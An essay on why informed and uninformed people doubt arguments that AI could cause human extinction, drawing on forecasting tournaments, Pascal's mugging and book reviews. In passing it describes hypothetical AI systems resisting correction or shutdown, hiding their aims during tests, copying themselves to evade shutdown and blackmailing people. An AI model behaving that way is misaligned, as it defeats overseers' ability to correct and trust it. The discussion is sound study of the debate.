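Resemblance to science fiction is a weak objection to arguments about AI risk. Exciting ideas spread through films whether or not they are true, so having heard about robot uprisings many times is not evidence for or against a real one. Krueger notes in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 *New Scientist* article, that Alan Turing expected machines to take control.

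Sceptics have less reason to demand a concrete explanation now that philosophers have written out the argument premise by premise. They can still fairly ask for more detail about premise 5, which says that people would fail to stop the systems. But a vivid story about how that failure might happen would not settle the matter, because each added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told.

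A comment under Krueger's post separates two versions of the rule about testing. The first is that researchers do better work when they quickly find out whether they are right, which is hard if they have only one chance to avoid a catastrophe. The commenter avoided AI safety for years for this reason and still considers it a major difficulty. The second is that people should believe only what someone has tested. That can't work for warnings about the future, because people have to decide whether to act before they can see whether a warning was correct. Researchers can test parts of premises 3 and 4 on existing AI systems, such as by checking whether a model resists correction. But as Krueger wrote in 2023, no safe experiment can show for certain whether a system would kill everyone.

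Prophets of doom have a poor record, and extreme predictions are generally unreliable. Both facts matter as much now as they did in 2019. They give people a good reason to start by assigning such predictions a low probability, but they don't show which premise of the argument is false.

Another commenter, a senior AI safety researcher, complained that Krueger had written some of the rules as straw men and that posts like this put people off the discussion. The complaint is fair, because "only outsiders worry" is easy to refute and a stronger rule was available: "the experts who worry have not convinced most of their colleagues that it is urgent."

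### When a claim has earned a hearing

Krueger thinks machine learning researchers should not refuse to consider AI risk when someone they respect or know personally presents a good case for it. He is unsure whether they have the same duty if they have only seen a few headlines about Musk.

Research on how people screen what they hear offers some support for this standard. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed. They distinguish this vigilance from distrust, comparing it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide but watch where others are going, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly.

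People can check the source of a claim or its content. A good source must be competent and honest. Judging this separately for every topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the speaker. They check the content by comparing it with what they already believe. They can't search their whole memory, but understanding a sentence already brings some related beliefs to mind. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people use those beliefs for an imperfect check that takes little extra effort.

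Suppose a stranger tells a software engineer that AI could end human control. The claim conflicts with her belief that programs do what programmers tell them to, and she knows nothing about the stranger. The easiest way to resolve the conflict is to assume that he is wrong. If a colleague whose judgement she trusts tells her the same thing, she has to either trust the colleague less or become less confident in her belief about programs. Krueger thinks the duty to listen begins at roughly this point.

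A speaker who has not earned that trust can still offer an argument. According to Sperber and colleagues, an argument works by showing listeners that they can't consistently accept the premises and reject the conclusion. The stranger could remind the engineer that her own programs often do things she never intended. She already knows this, so it makes premise 3 more believable without her having to trust him.

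Sperber and colleagues offer their account as a framework for research, and none of the experiments they review concerns AI. But some of those experiments suggest that people screen a claim more carefully when it matters to them. Daniel Gilbert showed participants statements about the meanings of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people believe first and doubt later. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find this automatic belief.

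A weakness of Krueger's standard is that it depends on whom a researcher knows. If Bensinger is right that worried researchers seldom share their concerns with colleagues, many researchers will never hear the case from someone they respect, so the standard will never require them to consider it. A standard based on a person's work would avoid this problem, because someone who builds advanced AI systems has more reason to examine the argument than a dentist does, whoever their friends are.

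### When a convincing argument is not evidence

Some listeners have a further reason for caution, because they know they are easy to persuade. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky when he was young. Velikovsky's account of the ancient world seemed obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed just as obviously correct, until the rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again. In the version he later reposted on Slate Star Codex, he says he stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong.

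Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history, so he should side with the professors and ignore even arguments he could not answer. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness. If someone finds false arguments in a field as convincing as true ones, they learn nothing from finding an argument convincing, and should keep the probability they started with. He applies the policy only to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks people who are less practised at arguing are right to apply it more widely, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything.

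Maciej Cegłowski, who works in the technology industry, applied this idea to AI risk in a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", published as *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He recalls driving home at night, listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories, and becoming convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. AI takeover scenarios give him the same feeling. He adds that many people who believe in them are extremely clever and can out-argue almost anyone, but that this does not guarantee they are right.

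Cegłowski distinguishes judging a strange claim by its arguments (the inside view) from judging it by who is making it and in what setting (the outside view). In his example, visitors in robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems unanswerable. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything the listener knows about such groups suggests a cult. Cegłowski thinks the listener should trust the outside view. He sees warning signs around AI risk too, including the promise of immortality, the urgency, the appeals for money and a habit of giving more credit to people with more outlandish ideas. He also disputes the argument's premises, so he does not simply dismiss it.

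Robes are a reason to dismiss a group's warning because groups like that are usually wrong. A listener who relies on such signs should keep checking whether they still apply. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* still recommended the talk in June 2026, but the people warning about AI had changed a good deal in ten years. They now included Yoshua Bengio, who was not part of a secluded group and had been reluctant to believe the warning.

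Alexander's policy is also less reassuring about AI than about ancient history. Historians agree that Velikovsky was wrong, so a reader who cannot judge the arguments knows whom to follow, but AI researchers disagree with one another. In 2023 their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5 per cent, and someone who defers to that figure should think catastrophe unlikely but not absurd.

### How much it proves that nobody can refute a claim

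An unanswered argument may prove little, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1 in every 100 alarming new claims is true, and a listener tries to refute each claim when she first hears it. She fails with 90 per cent of the true claims, because true claims are hard to refute. She also fails with 30 per cent of the false ones, because some have clever advocates and she doesn't know every subject.

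Out of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. She fails to refute 90 of the true ones and 2,970 of the false ones, so 90 of the 3,060 claims she can't refute are true, or about 2.9 per cent. Failing to refute a claim should therefore raise her probability that it is true from 1 per cent to about 2.9 per cent. She can honestly say that she doesn't know what is wrong with an argument but still thinks it is probably false.

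The result depends mainly on how well the listener spots false claims. In the next table, 1 per cent of claims are true, and every listener fails to refute 90 per cent of the true ones.

| Listener | Share of false claims they fail to refute | Probability that an unrefuted claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Finds everything convincing | 90% | 1% |
| The listener in the example | 30% | 2.9% |
| A specialist in the subject | 3% | 23% |

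The first row describes Alexander reading Velikovsky. The third row shows why a specialist who looks for the flaw in an argument and can't find it learns far more than a layperson would. So AI researchers have less excuse than the public for stopping at "I couldn't refute it, but so what?", at least where the premises concern their own field. But few of them are experts on whether governments would manage to stop a dangerous system.

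The starting figure of 1 in 100 matters too. If 1 in 10 such claims were true, the listener in the example would end up giving the claim a 25 per cent chance of being true. No starting figure is obviously right, because AI risk belongs to several groups of claims at once. Predictions that the world will end have a terrible record, while warnings from a technology's own inventors may have a better one. People who put AI risk in different groups will disagree even if they reason equally well.

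### Why a 3 per cent chance may still deserve a closer look

The example shows that the listener should not believe the claim, but it doesn't show whether anyone should investigate it. Of the claims she can't refute, 1 in 34 is true. If a thorough investigation costs £1 million, finding each true claim would cost about £34 million. That would be a waste of money for claims about minor nuisances, but cheap for claims about disasters that could kill millions of people and that an early warning could prevent.

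The listener doesn't have to investigate the claim herself. She can think it is probably false and still want somebody competent to check it. Some of the experts in Field's survey seem to hold a similar view of AI, since they thought catastrophic risks were overstated but agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

Cegłowski opens his talk with an example that fits this approach better than it fits dismissal. Before the first atomic test in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. The idea was extreme, but the physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for AI, which makes the AI risk argument harder to confirm, as he means to show, but also makes the danger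 harder to rule out.

### Why reliable rules fail on rare disasters

On his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander has also written about the dangers of relying on rules of thumb. He imagines a security guard who concludes that every noise at night is the wind. If the guard stops checking, he will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, but he will be no more use than a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it, because he was hired to catch the rare burglar.

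In another of Alexander's stories, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her experts study the lava and occasionally worry. Others secretly follow the rule that the volcano never erupts. The second group is nearly always right and never causes a false alarm, so successive queens promote its members until no other experts are left. The chance of at least one eruption over the story's 500 years is about 39 per cent.

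The queens' mistake was to treat their advisers' agreement as additional evidence. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that nothing will happen may become 99.999 per cent sure after hearing several experts say the same. But if the experts were only applying the same rule, their agreement is no reason to be more confident.

Krueger describes something similar in his own career. He knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and they were too quick to dismiss outsiders. This is one person's impression, and some of the researchers Gates interviewed did have reasons not to worry. Still, it suggests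 that outsiders should ask whether experts have examined the argument before being reassured by their lack of concern.

The failure of every past prediction of human extinction is weaker evidence against new ones than it seems, because people can look back only on a past in which humanity survived, however dangerous that past was. It is still some evidence, because prophets of doom have also predicted many smaller disasters that people would have survived to record, and were often wrong about those too.

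Rules of thumb are still useful for deciding what to examine when people know little else, but they matter less once better evidence is available. Suppose the listener who gives the claim a 2.9 per cent probability learns something that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her probability should rise to about 23 per cent. If she still answers that the idea sounds like science fiction, dismissing it no longer saves her time, because she already has the evidence. And if she applies her rules only to claims she dislikes, and readily believes that AI will soon cure cancer, a motive becomes a more plausible explanation for her dismissal than a low prior.

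### Pascal's mugging

A sceptic can object that if a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves attention, then anybody could demand attention for any wild claim by making the disaster bigger. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped start the modern debate about AI risk, invented it in a 2007 blog post about a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue in which a mugger uses Pascal's own principles to try to get money from him.

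Pascal multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. He thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. Suppose his wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers to repay him later with a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep this promise at one in a trillion (10<sup>−12</sup>). The offer is then worth 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 1,000 happy days, so he should hand over the wallet. If he becomes more doubtful, the mugger can promise more.

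Cegłowski thinks that concern about AI works the same way, and calls "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" its hallmark. He quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines the happiness of all future minds as teardrops that could refill the oceans every second for an immensely long time. Malaria and war seem minor next to stakes that large. Cegłowski says he heard the same kind of argument under communism, when the authorities told people to put up with hardship until they had fixed the world.

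The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety gave its author estimates such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent for extinction in the next decade, and never one in a sextillion. They are not a neutral sample, so their estimates are weak evidence of how large the risk is, but the estimates do show that the case for concern doesn't need astronomical stakes. Even the 2.9 per cent in the example is about 30 billion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. According to *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, people routinely prevent or insure against risks as small as one in a million.

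*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a 2026 post, makes a more careful version of the objection. It points out that what matters to someone deciding what to do is the chance that their own action will prevent the catastrophe, which can be tiny even if the catastrophe is likely. Suppose the risk is 3 per cent and a programme employing 3,000 people would reduce it by a tenth, to 2.7 per cent. On average, each person lowers the risk by one in a million.

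But the same is true of most large projects. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, where a single ballot very rarely decides an election. In the invented programme, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that 8 billion people die is worth 8,000 lives on average, without counting anyone in the distant future. A government would consider the whole programme, and a reduction of 0.3 percentage points is not tiny. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the programme would work. If nobody knows how to reduce the risk, or if the work might increase it, the estimate of 8,000 lives no longer holds.

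People can therefore take AI risk seriously without giving in to muggers if they consider the probability before the stakes. The mugger offers no evidence, and a second stranger could just as believably promise the same reward to anyone who keeps their wallet. A listener can ignore both promises. She can also set a minimum probability, such as one in a million, and disregard any claim below it, whatever the stakes. Any such minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and it will not exclude the thousands of claims at 3 per cent. For those she still needs something like Krueger's standard, or institutions that check claims for her.

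Some arguments for concern about AI are still open to the charge of being Pascal's muggings. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future. People argue much like this mugger when they say that the slightest reduction in AI risk outweighs every present need because trillions of people might one day live.

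### Quick dismissal by the concerned

People who worry about AI also have to screen what they hear. An AI safety researcher may receive many proposals for solving alignment, nearly all of which will fail. If she can't find the mistake in one of them after ten minutes, she should become only slightly more hopeful, for the same reason that the listener in the example should become only slightly more worried. She will seem closed-minded to the proposal's author, just as the sceptics do to her.

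People who worry about AI can also give the same answer regardless of the evidence, as Alexander's guard does. A watchman who shouts "robbers" at every noise will never miss a robber, but a rock with "robbers" written on it could replace him. Someone who treats every new AI model as a sign of approaching catastrophe is equally uninformative, even if one of the warnings eventually comes true.

The idea of epistemic learned helplessness is more awkward for people who came to worry about AI by reading a long and brilliant argument that it is dangerous, because some of them would also have believed Velikovsky. Those who know AI well can reply that they are judging a subject they understand. The rest were in much the same position as the listener in the example. Unless they had other evidence, finding no flaw in the argument should have left them only a little more worried.

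## The view that informed sceptics have found the arguments weak

Some sceptics know the AI risk argument as well as its proponents do. The fifth explanation is that they doubt it because its premises are weak, and it doesn't assume that they are uninformed, defensive, conformist or in a hurry. Thorstad fits this description, but one philosopher may not be typical. Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, looked at larger groups.

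### A tournament that changed few minds

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Specialists took part alongside superforecasters, who had achieved outstanding results in earlier forecasting competitions. Most questions in those competitions were about politics no more than two years ahead. The tournament's participants estimated various risks to humanity and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

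The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the chance of a wider catastrophe at 12 per cent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 and 2.13 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already think when nobody can soon prove them wrong.

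Their evidence for this second account is about people worried about AI risk. Strong believers in the risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how much risk other people would see. This overestimate is the reverse of pluralistic ignorance among the worried. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because the AI risk argument implies little danger until AI surpasses people.

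Scott Alexander suggested a simpler reason for the stalemate. He thought that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that nobody could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. If he was right, the tournament supports the first explanation, lack of exposure, and provides no evidence about informed sceptics.

### Eighty hours with the other side

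The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The eleven sceptics came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom the organisers expected to put that chance above 10 per cent. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the study and also funds work on AI risk.

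The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history. Both groups then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists in AI risk during three one-hour sessions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

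Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that would keep the human population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
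| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussion accounts for even less of the change in estimates than the table suggests. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned something like a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

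The definition of catastrophe is narrower than the one most people use for p(doom), because it excludes a permanent loss of control that people survive. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of catastrophe by moving some of the probability to AI takeover. But the definition doesn't explain the gap between the groups. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median sceptic said 1 per cent and the median concerned participant said 32 per cent.

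### What the stalemate shows

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists were similar. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone among the sceptics' best arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that failure to engage with each other was not the main cause of the groups' disagreement. They call their evidence for this moderate in the summary and strong in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems the better word, because people can repeat an argument accurately without seeing its force, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

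The journalist Dylan Matthews writes that if people disagreed because they had not heard the opposing views, so much exposure would have moved them more. That is a fair conclusion about these 22 people, but it does not extend to everyone who doubts AI risk. In Gates's interviews, many researchers new to AI alignment accepted the argument, so lack of exposure may still explain why many other people are sceptical.

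The organisers' choice of participants also made changes of mind unlikely. They wanted people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already spent four months debating the arguments in the tournament. Anyone it had persuaded to raise their estimate well above 1 per cent would not have qualified as a sceptic. The study resembles a drug trial on patients who have already taken the drug without benefit, so it reveals little about how an ordinary sceptic would respond to 80 hours of discussion. Trammell's selection effect had probably shaped the concerned group for longer.

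Small changes of mind are common in such projects, even when the participants are scholars with new experimental results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations described some change of belief, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. The participants in 2023 had far less new evidence, because experiments cannot directly test claims about the year 2100.

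If the AI risk argument must be weak because 80 hours did not convince the sceptics, then the case against it must also be weak, because 31 hours did not convince the concerned group. The study does show that careful, well-informed sceptics exist, a type missing from Yampolskiy's list, but we have to examine their reasons to find out whether they are right.

### Where the sceptics leave the argument

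These sceptics largely accepted premise 1. They gave a median probability of 90 per cent that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88 per cent. Most of them also did not expect humans to stay in charge for ever. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, though three sceptics said never. Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

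Both groups also saw a sizeable chance of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, but at different times.

| Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up exactly. The outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being, whether caused by deliberate misuse or by AI with the wrong goals. The groups therefore agreed much less about the AI risk argument than the bottom row suggests. Still, many of these sceptics took the risk seriously. One wrote that a 1 per cent risk is a high risk, and another put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because they considered themselves concerned too.

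Their objections mostly addressed the later premises. On premises 3 and 4, they argued that an AI system could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which would require killing people, and that a system trained on human data would probably pick up human values. Some doubted that deception and violence would be useful to an AI system, since both have drawbacks and risks. On premise 5, they expected people to respond forcefully to early harm, and thought AI would need far better robots to dominate the physical world. Concerned participants answered that an AI system could pay or blackmail people to act for it, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to remove a threat or take resources people depend on.

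Both sides also appealed to the rule that an outcome is less likely when it depends on many things happening. Many sceptics argued that extinction requires a long series of things to go wrong. A concerned participant with the pseudonym Teshi observed that people on the concerned side instead think survival requires a series of things to go right.

Suppose extinction requires four events, each with a 30 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of extinction is then about 0.8 per cent. Suppose instead that survival requires three successes, each with a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have been achieved. The probability of survival is then about 34 per cent. Both calculations are correct. The two sides disagree about what will happen if nobody takes special action, and multiplying probabilities cannot settle that.

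Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after cleverer humans arrived. Both groups drew on real history, but that doesn't establish how closely AI will resemble it. The working paper *Why They Disagree* similarly breaks down debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into differing premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals.

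The sceptics' views may not be fully consistent. They gave a median 2 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in at least one year before 2070, compared with 43 per cent among the concerned group. Someone who expects machines to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100 needs to explain why such growth is so unlikely. The sceptics' explanations included slow adoption and a long tail of tasks that would still need people, and such machines might also arrive after 2070. But these explanations are also predictions, and could be wrong.

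### What would change each side's mind

The participants also looked for cruxes. If a person changed their mind about a crux, they would also change their mind about the main question. The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives the median answers for four of these.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of it | Concerned chance of it | Sceptics' estimate of catastrophe if it happens | Concerned estimate if it happens |
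|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% for extinction from AI | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |

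Each group would learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds. If alignment researchers changed their minds, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence, because people whose reasoning they trust would not change their minds without a reason, though conformity could also explain the result.

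The first event in the table did most to narrow the gap. For example, Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake would move to 0.22 per cent and Yael to 30.5, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, Blake would stay near 0.2 and Yael would fall to 19.4, narrowing it to about 19. Blake gave the event a 15 per cent chance and Yael 31.5 per cent, which the organisers combined into 22 per cent. With that probability, the expected gap is roughly 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale, the event removes about 5 per cent of the disagreement.

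Arithmetic partly explains that result. People who reason consistently cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average, because they would already have changed it. By Yael's own probabilities, her expected future estimate is still 22.9 per cent. The gap narrows only because the combined probability is lower than hers. Someone at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of reaching 1 per cent. So the 5 per cent figure does not mean that evidence could not change sceptics' estimates, since the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if the evaluators did find those abilities.

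The forecasts can change considerably with the time participants spend on a question. After ten minutes on whether AI would kill increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median concerned participant said such events would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37 per cent. After about an hour, the median answer was 17 per cent, which is lower than their estimate without the events.

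### Three objections and the replies to them

People outside the study have developed the case against the premises in more detail. In a 2020 podcast interview, Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained that the classic versions of the argument by Bostrom and Yudkowsky depend on vague concepts, such as "intelligence" and "goals", and on toy examples, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. In these examples, a machine becomes immensely capable and then pursues a badly chosen goal, whereas developers of real systems shape abilities and goals together. A tidying robot that smashed every vase in its way would be bad at its job, and its makers would correct it long before it could outwit them. This objection applies to premise 3, that it is difficult to give AI systems the intended goals.

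The best reply does not rely on the paperclip example. Stella, a concerned participant in the 2023 study, pointed out that a model can match human behaviour on its training data without working as a human mind does, and may then act differently in unfamiliar situations. Correcting the robot's visible mistakes therefore does not prove that it has the goal its makers wanted. This argument shows that such a mismatch is possible, but not how often it would be dangerous. Stella also said that one of the sceptics' best arguments is that the concepts involved are vague.

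In 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published a list of holes in the basic case for AI risk. Some concern premises 3 and 4. For example, AI systems might be useful while pursuing goals only loosely, and values slightly different from ours might still produce a good future. Another concerns premise 5. Large companies can do things that no individual can, and their aims differ from everyone else's. If that were enough to take control from humanity, companies should already have done so.

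A defender of premise 5 can reply that companies consist of people, who need sleep, care about outsiders and sometimes report wrongdoing. Unlike a company's best engineer, an AI system could be copied a thousand times, and AI systems could work faster and more cheaply than people. These differences make the comparison less reassuring, but the defender now has to show that AI would outgrow everything that keeps companies in check, including other AI systems, and the five premises alone do not show that.

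Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a different charge in their November 2025 essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argued that believers in AI risk do not say what observation would prove them wrong. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the outcome of this debate. Their charge applies especially to premise 3. Believers count it as support if a model misbehaves in a test, but if it behaves well, they can say that it is still too weak to do harm or that it is hiding its real aims.

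The concerned participants in the 2023 study did name events that would reassure them, which partly answers the charge that nothing could change their minds. But they expected little reassurance from tests. If evaluators found none of the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall only from 25 to about 23 per cent. The large falls in the table depend on the judgement of experts, most of them on the concerned side. The charge is therefore too strong, but it is fair to complain that ordinary good behaviour by AI models would change the participants' minds so little. A similar complaint applies to some sceptics, such as Claire, who put the risk at 0.0000001 per cent, an estimate so low that evidence could hardly affect it.

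### How reviewers treated a book-length version

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. The book argues that training produces AI systems with goals nobody chose, much as evolution left humans with a taste for sweet things instead of a simple wish for descendants. It concludes that a superintelligent system of this kind would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building one.

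The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution in premise 3, since AI developers can inspect, test and retrain their systems with a purpose in mind, whereas evolution has no purpose. Clara Collier, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the argument assumed a sudden leap in AI abilities, and that the book did little to defend this assumption. Without such a leap, people could learn from the mistakes of weaker systems, so her objection affects premise 5. Both reviewers knew the literature well and took the risk seriously, so their criticism is hard to attribute to ignorance or fear of the subject. Alexander also found the book's story of an AI takeover unconvincing, although he shares much of the authors' concern.

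Other reviews focused on the book's tone or its authors. Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual. *The Atlantic* ran Adam Becker's review under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". A reader could agree with both descriptions and still not know which premise is false. However, a book reviewer can reasonably judge tone, and a general reader who dislikes it may reasonably decide to hear the case from somebody else.

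The book's reception therefore supports more than one explanation, since some reviewers rejected its arguments and others disliked how it sounded. The best-informed critics also rejected a stronger claim than the AI risk argument makes. Someone can think, as MacAskill and Collier do, that catastrophe is far from certain and still be concerned about it.

### How well the sceptics have forecast AI

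Superforecasters are worth listening to mainly because of their record, and on AI that record has been poor. In 2022 they expected that AI would win a gold medal in 2035 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

In September 2025 the institute compared other forecasts from the tournament with what had happened. Superforecasters had on average given only a 9.7 per cent chance to the results that AI achieved on a set of benchmarks, according to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts did better, at about 25 per cent, but also underestimated progress. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress too.

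These errors weaken the case of sceptics whose main argument is that dangerous AI is far off. Several participants in the 2023 study argued that 2100 was too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, and they should now be less sure. But they expected the longest delays in getting AI to run factories or robots, which is different from solving competition problems.

Low expectations of AI also do not seem to explain these people's scepticism. In 2023 they gave AI a 70 per cent chance of mastering a demanding coding task by 2030, slightly higher than the concerned group's 65 per cent. They gave it a 20 per cent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by then, twice the concerned group's figure.

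Correcting sceptics' views about the speed of AI progress would also leave most of the disagreement in place. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI far beyond human ability will arrive in time to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and a 0.6 per cent chance that it would then cause one. The combined probability is 0.12 per cent, the sceptics' final median. If fast progress convinced this sceptic that such AI was certain to arrive in time, the probability would rise to 0.6 per cent, still far below the concerned group's 20 per cent. To reach 20 per cent, the sceptic would have to change their mind about premises 3 to 5, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about those.

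## Whether arguments or events change minds

Fast progress on benchmarks would leave a typical informed sceptic far from alarmed. Most people, though, have never estimated how likely each premise is. They hear somebody make the case for AI risk, or read that an AI system has done something frightening. The five explanations of scepticism differ on whether each would make them more worried.

| If sceptics mainly | an argument should | an alarming event should |
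|---|---|---|
| have not heard the argument | raise their estimates, most of all among newcomers | raise them by introducing more people to the argument |
| are protecting something | meet resistance, most of all from people with much to lose | have little effect until doubt becomes hard to defend |
| follow their peers and their camp | succeed or fail according to who makes it | move each camp in the direction its leaders take |
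| dismiss alarming claims as a sensible habit | have little effect on its own | have more effect, because a clever speaker cannot talk it into existence |
| find the argument weak | lose its effect once people also read the objections | matter only if it bears on a premise they doubt |

Most of these explanations are consistent with an argument having little effect, so that result doesn't show which one is right. Checking whether objections cancel the argument's effect, and whether the same event changes minds in one camp but not the other, is more informative.

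### A small poll and an argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls from 2024 that presented arguments for AI risk to about 570 ordinary Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Katja Grace and Nathan Young had written up the usual arguments and were curious whether the ones they found weak would also fail to convince other people. Each respondent estimated how likely very advanced AI is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

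In the main poll, 20 per cent of respondents (roughly 100 people) raised their estimate, 15 per cent (roughly 75) lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 per cent. If everyone who changed their estimate had tossed a coin to choose a direction, a gap this large between the two groups would appear about 7 per cent of the time, so the arguments may have had a slight effect or none.

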